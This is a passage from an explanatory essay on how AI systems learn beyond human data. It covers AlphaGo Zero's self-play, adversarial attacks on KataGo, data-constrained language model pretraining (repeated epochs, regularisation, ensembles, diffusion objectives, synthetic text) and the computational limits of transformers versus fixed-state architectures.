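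Each move's search probability π is the share of simulations that went through it. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to π, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, so that the search sometimes tries moves it would otherwise ignore. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and every position gets a label z of +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost.

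Training then adjusts the parameters θ to minimise

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the error in predicting the winner. The sum over moves pulls the network's probabilities toward those of the search. The last term, with a very small c, penalises large parameters to discourage overfitting. For example, if the search put 75% of its visits on one move and 25% on another, while the network had given them probabilities of 30% and 50%, the sum contributes 1.08 to the loss. It would contribute 0.56 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network's value v was 0.2, the first term is 0.64 when the player won and 1.44 when the player lost.

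After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces that network in generating self-play games.

The loop works because the search, as in Leela, finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The fully trained program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network simply played its most probable move. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. It remained far weaker than its teacher, as the chess students did, but whatever it learned from the search made the next search stronger. The network is also trained to predict the winner, which ties the loop to actual game results. Without this, the network and the search could keep reinforcing each other's errors.

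### Human games or self-play

To compare data sources, Silver and colleagues trained a network by self-play for three days, generating 4.9 million games. They trained an identical network for three days on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server, to predict each human move and the eventual winner.

The human-trained network was the stronger player at first, but the self-play system was beating it within 24 hours of training. The human-trained network stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, with 54.3% correct against 49.0%. The self-play system overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it by 100 games to 0 after 72 hours.

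The self-play network also predicted the winners of professional games better, with a mean squared error of 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the network trained on human games. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text states the opposite.) It therefore judged positions better, even though it chose the same moves as the human players less often. A network that predicts human moves well also reproduces the mistakes humans share.

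Silver and colleagues concluded that self-play takes only a few more hours to train and reaches a much better final level. But the two runs differed in more than the source of the games. The human-trained network was given one correct move per position, while the self-play network was given the search's probabilities for every move. In chess, labels that named only the best move produced the weakest players. The human games were also a fixed collection, while self-play kept producing new ones. To stop the human-trained network from overfitting to the results of that collection, the researchers cut the weight on predicting the winner to a hundredth. A cleaner test would keep the human positions and relabel them by search, as Ruoss and colleagues did in chess with Stockfish.

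Self-play also produced the kind of skill discovery that the theory of transcendence does not cover. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences of professional play and later preferred previously unknown variations. It understood ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

DeepMind then trained a larger version, the one rated 5,185, for 40 days on 29 million self-play games. In the same tournament, AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games, had a rating of 4,858, and AlphaGo Lee had 3,739. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11 in a match at tournament speed, close to the 87% win rate expected from their 327-point rating gap.

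The match is weaker evidence against human data than it looks. Master used the same kind of network, search algorithm and reinforcement learning as AlphaGo Zero, but its network also received hand-designed features of the position, and its search used rollouts, which are fast games played to the end to estimate who is winning. Silver and colleagues don't report how long Master trained or how large its network was. Differences in any of these could account for some of the 327 points. Master had also beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human games did not hold it at human level. The KGS-trained network lacked the self-play training that Master received after learning from human games.

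### Four networks on the same games

To compare architectures, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs with the same loss on the last 2 million games from a finished self-play run. Each design used either plain convolutional layers, as in AlphaGo Lee, or residual layers, which add the input of each block to its output and so make deep networks easier to train. Each also predicted the moves and the value with either two separate networks or one network with two outputs.

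Residual networks scored over 600 Elo points higher than non-residual ones in games with five seconds per move. They were also much deeper, with 39 layers instead of 12, so some of the gain may come from depth rather than the residual connections.

Joining the two networks added about another 600 points. It changed what the layers learn as well as the architecture, because the same layers now learn both to match the search and to predict the winner, tasks that had been split between two networks. Move prediction became slightly less accurate and value prediction more accurate. Silver and colleagues attribute part of the gain to speed, since one network needs less computation than two and leaves time for more simulations. They give more weight to the shared layers, which have to learn features useful for both tasks.

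Trained on the same data, the old and new designs ended up about 1,200 points apart. This is hard to reconcile with Betker's claim that only the dataset matters in the end. But the networks trained on a fixed schedule, so the experiment cannot show whether the older design would have caught up if given more games or more search time.

Later self-play programs have gained from another design change, the transformer. Matovic's *Lc0 Blog Post* quotes the developers of Leela Chess Zero, who reported in 2024 that their strongest transformer was nearly 300 Elo points above their strongest convolutional network when neither used search. A transformer version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has since come out. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes it in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* as significantly stronger at essentially the same speed.

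### What the loop needs

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would work on other "structured problems", such as protein folding, saving energy and finding new materials. The technical paper makes a narrower claim, that the approach is most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole position. It also lists the knowledge built into the program, including the complete rules of Go.

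Exact rules matter because the search must compute the position that follows each move. This requirement has proved the easiest to relax. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2020, learned a model of what its actions would lead to and planned with that. Hidden information is harder to handle. In poker and Stratego, the successful programs used other methods for finding a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

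The loop also needs a clear winner, because z is its only signal from outside. A simple program can score a finished game of Go, but no such program exists for an essay or a business plan. If a learned model does the scoring instead, the search will favor outputs that the model scores too highly. Mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers are closer to Go, and reinforcement learning on language models uses them. But these problems lack an opponent, so they don't automatically get harder as the learner improves, as games do in self-play.

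Self-play also requires a very large number of trials. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the three-day run involved some 1.6 trillion simulations. At one second each, that many laboratory trials would take about 50,000 years. Protein folding has no fast, exact simulator like the one for Go, and DeepMind's later success there came mainly from training on structures that laboratories had already measured.

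### Positions that self-play rarely visits

Even in Go, where all these conditions hold, self-play leaves weaknesses. A program that plays only itself learns from the positions that players like itself reach, and an opponent can try to steer the game into other positions. Practical training is not guaranteed to reach the unexploitable strategy that idealised forms of self-play converge to in theory.

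Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, which learns much as AlphaGo Zero did. They kept KataGo's network fixed and had an adversary play against it, training the adversary only on its own moves. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by inducing it to pass too early. After a hand-written rule blocked this trick, a second adversary exploited a deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

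The adversary is a weak Go player that human amateurs beat easily. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even when the program started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The unmodified adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played.

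Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training a new attacker against each defended program. The table lists these attackers' results alongside the earlier ones. The researchers estimate that the December 2023 version of KataGo is already superhuman with 64 simulations per move.

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
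|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on further attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer trained by self-play | 65,536 | 78% |

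From December 2022, KataGo's developer tried the simplest defence, which was to start a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but further training adapted it to the new networks. The 27% in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network. An attacker could induce it to give away two stones that it could not win back because of a rule against repeating positions. The attacker won 91% of games this way at 512 simulations per move.

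The researchers' own version of the defence, which alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, gave partial protection. A newly trained attacker that used less than 5% of the defended program's compute won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

To test whether convolutional layers caused the vulnerability, Tseng and colleagues then replaced them with a vision transformer, a transformer for images, and trained it only on its own games. It reached roughly the level of top human players but remained vulnerable. At 512 simulations, it lost 2.5% of its games against the original adversary, which had trained only against a convolutional network. They concluded that convolution was not the cause and that self-play probably was, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may give a program too little reason to explore. They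 did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

Gaps in the data cannot fully explain these failures. The defended networks trained on many ring positions but still failed on variants that a human would find no harder. An amateur can learn the general rule from a brief explanation, while the networks seem to need examples of each variant. This suggests that the networks generalise poorly, which a different architecture might improve. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed residual and transformer blocks and cut an adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, success against one adversary is weak evidence of safety, since the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested also stopped known attackers but lost to new ones.

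Wider training data can help with ordinary play too. According to KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, further self-play from diverse starting positions made a network much stronger on the 9 × 9 board than KataGo's main networks. That network also had months of extra training on this one board size, so the variety of positions may explain only part of the improvement. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of different strategies, or finding ways to generate attacks with less compute. In their nine-round experiment, producing the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defence.

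Players still consider the weakness unfixed. Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo Master in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the remark in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This anecdote does not show how KataGo's new transformer networks would perform.

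A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo by more conventional means. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he won a three-game match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. The handicap is worth about 18 points, and some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. Before the match, Shin said that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

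Afterwards Shin remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Self-play may be part of the reason. A program trained this way predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, so it is unlikely to favor a risky move that only a weaker player would answer wrongly.

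## Language models trained on a fixed amount of text

A program that learns Go through self-play can generate as many games as its developers can pay for, but language models learn mainly from human-written text, the supply of which grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining, the next-token phase that produces a base model, grows fourfold. Forecasts of when the text will run out have varied. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) cited a forecast that high-quality English text would run out in 2024. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu et al., 2025) cites a projection that all public human-written text may be exhausted by 2028.

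Several groups have therefore studied how much more a model can learn from the same text. They fix a small dataset, train for as long as the model keeps improving, and vary the objective or the training recipe.

### What repeated text is worth

The simplest way to get more out of a fixed collection is to train on it more than once. Each full pass is called an epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* measured the value of extra epochs with more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. It assumes that every epoch is worth a constant fraction less than the one before. Adding up the epochs then gives, to a close approximation, an effective amount of data

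D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of different tokens in the collection and R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch. D′ takes the place of D in the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. The constant R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value, and the fitted figure was about 15, so each epoch is worth about 6% less than the last.

That figure implies that training for four epochs on the same text helps as much as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen epochs help as much as about 10.5 times as much, and the benefit never exceeds that of 16 times as much, however many epochs are added. The four-epoch prediction held up well in a direct test. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

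The paper discounts surplus parameters in the same way and finds that they lose value faster than repeated text. But its formula is inaccurate at high epoch counts, because it allows extra epochs to become worthless but never harmful. Real models trained for too long, such as those trained for 44 epochs, began to memorise the collection, and their loss on new text rose. The paper suggests that suitable regularisation, meaning any measure that discourages a network from memorising its examples, might prevent this.

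### Stronger regularisation and many models

Kim and colleagues tested that suggestion by limiting the training data to 200 million tokens from DCLM, a filtered web collection, and setting no limit on compute. The sample is a tiny fraction of DCLM, which *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) puts at about 3 trillion tokens, selected from 240 trillion tokens of raw web pages.

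The baseline was the standard recipe, with the number of epochs and the learning rate (the size of each training step) tuned separately for each model size. Its loss on held-out text soon stopped improving. Too many epochs raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss the baseline reached was 3.75.

They then tuned the weight decay too. Like the penalty on large parameters in AlphaGo Zero's loss, weight decay keeps parameters small, in this case by shrinking each one slightly at every training step. Developers usually set it to 0.1 out of habit. The best value turned out to be 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest models. With these settings, bigger models were always better, and the loss followed

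L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The second term, 3.43, is the predicted loss of an infinitely large model. By this formula the model with 1.4 billion parameters was already within 0.04 of it, so adding parameters had little left to offer.

Kim and colleagues got better results by averaging the outputs of several models, called an ensemble. They trained the models on the same text, but with different random starting parameters and a different order of examples. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each was enough to beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size. The table gives the level that each recipe approaches.

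| Recipe, always with the same 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard weight decay, best model size and number of epochs | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger single model | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of ever more 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same ensemble, with settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 |
| Ensemble of ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 |

Ensembles did better with about twice as many epochs and half the weight decay, so each member overfitted more than a good single model would. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that may explain why this helps. In this theory, when the data contain several clues to the right answer, a single network tends to learn only some of them, and separately trained networks learn different ones.

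The drop from 3.75 to 3.17 means that the ensemble gives the correct next token about 1.8 times the probability, on a geometric average. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. However, 3.17 comes from two successive extrapolations. The researchers trained ensembles of up to five models at each of four model sizes, extrapolated to infinitely many models at each size, and then extrapolated those four results to infinite model size. The results from models they actually trained are firmer. The standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match their best ensemble, which had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and 2.09 times as much to match one such model with strong weight decay.

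The ensemble raised the ceiling for a fixed amount of text, but it may not raise the ceiling when text is unlimited. On 200 million tokens, the standard recipe could not match the ensemble's loss with any amount of compute. But when Kim and colleagues repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the curves for all three main recipes pointed to nearly the same loss with infinite text, between 1.89 and 1.96. If those curves hold that far out, the better recipes would only reduce the amount of text needed to reach a given loss. Betker's claim that models trained on the same dataset converge fits the case of unlimited text better than it fits the experiment with 200 million tokens.

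The shortage of text still matters even with the best recipe. The standard recipe is about 1.85 above the limit for infinite text, and the best recipe closes 0.58 of that gap, a little under a third. Closing the rest would take more data or a method not tried in this experiment.

The lower loss came with better performance on tasks. On three sets of questions about science and everyday physical reasoning, the best ensemble beat the best standard model by over 9% on average. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes before looking at these tests, so they could not have tuned the recipes to them.

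They also continued training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B language model on mathematical web text. With 4 billion tokens and default settings, its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24.3% to 30.6%. Smaller batches and repeated epochs raised it to 35.8%, and an ensemble of eight such models reached 40.6%. A single model trained with default settings on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. This comparison somewhat favours the ensemble, because nobody tuned the settings for the larger run and an ensemble of eight takes eight times as much compute to run. Weight decay made no useful difference here, so strong regularisation does not always help.

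A public contest now has entrants train models under similar terms, with 100 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. The model with the lowest loss on held-out text wins.

### Learning to fill gaps in any order

Other researchers have changed the objective. A masked diffusion language model usually has the same kind of transformer as an ordinary language model, but training hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, anywhere from almost none to all of them. The model learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, it starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. When a passage is repeated in training, a diffusion model has a new random set of hidden tokens to predict, while an ordinary model has the same predictions to make as before.

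Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 next-token models and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens, for up to 800 epochs. After one epoch, the diffusion models performed much worse than the next-token models. With 100 million tokens and longer training, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs and then overfitted. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting. The researchers fitted the repetition formula to their runs and got an R* of about 31 for next-token models and about 500 for diffusion models.

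They also estimated the amount of compute C at which diffusion catches up, for a collection of U tokens:

C = 192 × U^2.174

For 100 million tokens, the formula gives a crossover at about 5 × 10^19 operations. Doubling the text multiplies the necessary compute by 4.5, so diffusion is the better choice only where text is very scarce relative to compute. For the 1.4 trillion tokens that Chinchilla trained on, the crossover is at about 5 × 10^28 operations, over 80,000 times the compute Chinchilla used. That figure is an extreme extrapolation from collections of at most 100 million tokens, but it suggests that developers with trillions of tokens have little reason to switch to diffusion yet.

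The gains also appeared in tasks, though unevenly. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a 2.3-billion-parameter diffusion model on 500 million tokens for 130 epochs. It predicted the last word of a passage correctly 22.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best next-token model, and answered 79.1% of a set of science questions correctly, compared with 67.8%. The next-token model did slightly better on two of the nine tests, and both models scored close to chance on some others.

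Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover with larger models. A diffusion model with a billion parameters learned about as much from 0.5 billion tokens as a next-token model did from 1.5 billion. After 480 epochs on a billion tokens, a diffusion model chose the right ending for a short description 56% of the time, against 41% for a next-token model. On MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, it scored 33% against 29%. The diffusion models eventually overfit too, but much later than the next-token models.

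Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs more than 100 times the training compute of a next-token model to reach its best performance. Generating text with a diffusion model also takes 16 to 4,700 times as much compute by their calculations, depending on the length of the text.

### Was it the objective?

Unlike next-token prediction, the diffusion objective lets the model predict tokens in any order and also feeds it noisy input. Adding noise to the input is a well-known way to reduce overfitting, so both groups tried to separate the two effects by adding noise to next-token models.

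Prabhudesai and colleagues hid some of a next-token model's input tokens, or randomly cut some of the connections through which it draws on earlier positions. Neither change lowered the loss. Training the model on 16 different orderings of each passage brought it close to the diffusion model, so they attributed the diffusion model's advantage to the variety of orderings. Ni and colleagues, by contrast, found that masking 10% of the input improved their next-token model, as did dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal signals during training. Neither method closed the gap with the diffusion model.

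Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six tests. An ordinary next-token model scored 46.8%, and a diffusion model scored 48.1%. A next-token model trained on randomly masked input, as the diffusion model was, scored 48.0%, so the masking seemed to account for nearly all of the difference. Ordinary regularisation did better still, with 50.0% from raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 and 51.3% from a small amount of dropout in the feed-forward layers.

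These results conflict with those of Ni and colleagues on dropout. The two groups used different model sizes and datasets, and where dropout is applied may also matter. Gao and colleagues found that dropout in the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, stopped the overfitting but didn't noticeably improve the test scores.

The most direct evidence comes from *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which first reproduced the reported advantage of diffusion models using 100 million tokens and models with 257 million parameters. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the next-token model had a loss of 3.88 and the diffusion model 3.60. With the kind of strong weight decay that Kim and colleagues had recommended, the next-token model's loss fell to 3.42 and the diffusion model's to 3.48. Results were similarly close at 140 and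 664 million parameters.

The last difference does not show that next-token prediction is better, because the figure for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss and Xu and colleagues had tuned the weight decay for the next-token model. Even so, they had recreated the original gap and removed it by fixing the regularisation, which is strong evidence that the earlier comparisons used a poor baseline. Ni and colleagues may have had the same problem, since their next-token models got worse as they grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters, as those of Kim and colleagues had beyond 600 million before they raised the weight decay. Rerunning the larger models with strong weight decay would test this better than the resemblance does.

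Such a rerun would also have to measure skill directly, because a model whose loss has stopped improving may still be getting better at tasks. Ni and colleagues found that a next-token model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests could keep rising long after its loss on held-out text began to worsen. The overfitted model became overconfident and gave all the options lower probabilities, which raised the loss, but the gap between right and wrong answers kept widening. In another test, the highest-quality text gave the best task scores, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest loss.

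Masking seems to improve on strong weight decay alone. Xu and colleagues kept the next-token objective but trained on each passage twice, once intact and once with some tokens masked. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317 and improved six of eight task scores. They estimate that the method is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. Larger models, which have more capacity to memorise, benefited more, while the loss of the smallest model, with 72 million parameters, fell by only 0.006.

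In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain from methods of this kind. They trained a next-token model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens, and its loss reached a minimum of 4.015 after 16 epochs. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841, and hiding the same share lowered it to 3.910. Random tokens may help more than hidden ones because the model has to detect which tokens are wrong. The best result, 3.805, came from combining a lower rate of replacement with reading some passages backwards and sometimes predicting a token further ahead than the next one.

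However, they used a weight decay of 0.033, whereas the best value Kim and colleagues found for a model of the same size was 0.8. Better regularisation might eliminate much of the improvement, as it eliminated the advantage of diffusion in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

Xu and colleagues also found that the loss formula is a poor predictor of how well a large model can perform when trained on a small collection of text. The formula adds the effects of model size and data separately, so it implies that having less text should raise the loss of small and large models by the same amount. In their experiments, which used between 100 and 400 million tokens, the increase was greater for larger models.

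### Synthetic and rephrased text

A fixed collection of text can also be extended with text written by a model. If that model learned only from the same collection, its text cannot, in principle, add information about the world. Training models on the output of earlier models can make them steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless found that training on a model's own output can help. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, had it generate text without a prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original text and the generated text. The new model performed better than the first and roughly matched 3.43, the predicted limit for an infinitely large model trained directly on the original text. They attribute the absence of collapse to keeping the original text in the mixture.

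An ensemble of eight models, each with 300 million parameters, had a loss of 3.32. A single 300-million-parameter model trained on both the original text and text generated by the ensemble reached 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model trained directly. The model trained with the ensemble's text kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over direct training and needed an eighth of the compute to run.

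Neither experiment added new facts, so the gain must have come from presenting the same information in a form that was easier to learn from. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that a student trained on its teacher's output acts like an ensemble of the two. If that is right, this kind of synthetic text works for much the same reason as ensembles, and the benefits of the two methods may overlap.

Rephrased text is harder to judge. A language model rewrites existing documents, for example as explanations or as questions and answers. According to Kim and colleagues, developers of the strongest open-source models have adopted the method. But if the rewriting model has trained on far more text than the documents it rewrites, it can add facts and explanations missing from them. The model trained on the rewritten text then benefits from a larger dataset, so the result is little evidence of how much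 a model can learn from a fixed collection. A fair test would use a rewriter that had learned only from the documents it rewrites. Ni and colleagues also raise the practical objection that a rewriting system needs expert design and isn't guaranteed to improve the model in every area.

Adding real text of a different kind, such as code, can also make up for a shortage of ordinary text. Unlike paraphrasing, this adds new data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that mixing Python code into a limited supply of ordinary text could double the effective number of tokens, even when every test was in natural language.

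Model-written text can also contain new information if it is filtered by something other than a model, such as the rules of Go in self-play or a program that checks answers in mathematics.

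## Replacing or changing the transformer

The experiments with a fixed collection of text changed the objective or the training recipe, but nearly all of them used a transformer. The architecture could limit a model in two ways. It may be unable to perform a given computation, which sets a ceiling that more data won't raise. Or it may be able to perform the computation but need a lot of data and compute to learn it, in which case a better design may only reach the same level sooner.

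### A fixed number of layers

A transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers, and each layer processes all positions in the text at once. A model with 32 layers therefore has 32 rounds of computation to produce its next token, however many parts the problem has.

Suppose a ball is under the third of five cups, and the input lists a series of swaps: 3 with 5, 1 with 2, 5 with 4. The ball moves to cup 5, stays there during the second swap, and ends up under cup 4. A person follows it one swap at a time. A transformer that has to answer immediately can save time by combining swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds, and a thousand take about ten. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers will fail on long enough lists if it uses this method.

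Probably no other method avoids the problem. Tracking the cups is an example of simulating a finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes proofs that a transformer that answers immediately cannot simulate every such machine, whatever its parameters. The proofs assume that two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which is widely believed but unproven. A similar result applies to deciding whether a map of one-way streets contains a route from A to B.

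These limits apply to a single pass through the network. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each written token starts a new pass through all the layers. In each pass, it only has to read the last position it wrote, look up the next swap and write the new position. In the example, it writes 5, then 5 again, then 4. The written text, which researchers call a chain of thought, carries the state of the calculation from one pass to the next.

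Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds. Let CoT(t(n)) be the problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens before it answers, where n is the length of the input. They prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. SPACE(t(n) + log n) is the set it can solve with about t(n) + log n cells of memory. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain whose length grows with log n has roughly ten tokens and adds little. A chain of about 1,000 tokens is enough for the cups and for every other finite-state machine. For the street map, a chain that grows with the square of the input length, here roughly a million tokens, is enough, though a shorter one might do. With chains of any polynomial length, transformers can solve exactly the problems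 that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reviews such results and adds that written steps let a network with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise require proportionally more layers.

The same parameters can therefore have a lower ceiling when the model must answer immediately than when it can write intermediate text first. However, the theorems are about what some setting of the parameters could do, assuming idealised attention and a slightly modified normalisation step. They don't guarantee that training will find that setting.

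### A fixed-size memory

A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the input. Other architectures compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size, so long inputs take much less memory and computation. These architectures include LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language processing before transformers, and newer designs such as Mamba and linear attention.

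Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, showed what this saving costs with the simple task of repeating a string. A state of b bits can take 2^b different values, and there are D^L strings of L tokens if the vocabulary has D tokens. Two strings that leave the model in the same state must produce the same output. The model can therefore repeat at most 2^b of the D^L strings, and its error rate on random strings is at least

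1 − 2^b / D^L

A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each can hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, whatever data the model is trained on. For longer strings, the share the model can repeat falls by a factor of 50,000 with each additional token.

A transformer can copy a string by finding the last few tokens it wrote in the original and writing the token that came next. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this with a number of parameters that grows only logarithmically with the string's length. The method fails only when the same short sequence occurs twice. The transformers they trained seem to have learned something similar, since their accuracy dropped when a string contained repeated sequences of five or more tokens.

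In practice, models with a fixed-size state do badly long before they reach the proven limit. When trained to copy strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. Jelassi and colleagues also compared two existing families of language models, Pythia (transformers) and Mamba (fixed-size state), which had been trained on the same text. Mamba was slightly better at predicting text. But when the models had to look up a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries, a Pythia with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba with 2.8 billion.

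The order of the information matters too. In a related lookup task, fixed-state models performed perfectly when the search key came before the text, because they could find the match without storing the rest. They performed poorly when the key came last and they had to store everything.

Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, found the same weakness in much larger models. At Meta, he trained 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens. In one test, five sentences each give a person's year of birth, with unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and the model has to state one of the years. Without the Wikipedia text, every model was right at least 99% of the time. With 2,000 tokens of it, the best fixed-state model with 8 billion parameters scored 68%, while both transformers of that size scored above 97%. With 4,000 tokens, the best fixed-state model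 scored 50% and the better transformer scored 95%.

Five names and years take up very little of these models' memory, so the failure comes from what the models learned to store. Allen-Zhu does not rule out that much longer training would fix it. Standard benchmarks don't reveal the problem, and the best fixed-state models averaged higher than the transformers across 13 of them. Even popular retrieval tests can miss it, because the sentence to be retrieved is an artificial one about a "magic number" that stands out from the surrounding text.

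Developers have responded with hybrids, which combine attention layers with fixed-state layers. Qwen3-Next, a 2025 model from Alibaba, alternates the two, and Falcon-H1, from the same year, runs them in parallel. The proof does not apply to hybrids because their attention layers keep a record of every token, but this makes memory use grow with the input again. The usual explanation for hybrids is that attention provides quality and the other layers save compute. Allen-Zhu suggests that fixed-state layers are good at stored knowledge and very short contexts, and that attention is needed to recall anything from more than a few hundred tokens back. His main runs support this explanation but do not test it, because they included no hybrids.

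### What training finds

Another of Allen-Zhu's tests was too hard for nearly all the models, including transformers. Three sentences each give a person's year of birth, and three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model has to give the birth year of one of these other people. The input is about 100 tokens long, and guessing among the three years would score 33%. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers clearly did better than guessing, scoring about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of other text separated the sentences.

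The limit on layers cannot explain this, because the question takes two dependent steps and these transformers have 32 layers. Training on a trillion tokens of web text did not reliably produce the skill.

Small transformers can learn much longer chains if the training data contains them. Allen-Zhu (2025), whose study *Physics of Language Models* led to these experiments, trained small networks on artificial tasks. In one task, the model gets a shuffled list of links, such as "A leads to B", and must name the item k links after a given one, with k as high as 16, without writing out the steps. When every architecture had the same small improvement, described below, transformers managed chains two to four times as long as fixed-state models did. The fixed-state models stored about 40% more facts per parameter.

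Both data and architecture therefore limited this skill. Almost no architecture learned to follow even two links without suitable examples. When the training data included such examples, the transformers learned far longer chains than the other architectures. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining because he expects the skill to be hard to teach later.

### The same comparison at different scales

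Comparing architectures using small models can be misleading. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs at Google, including convolutional networks and several kinds of transformer. The design that performed best in small models did not always perform best in larger ones.

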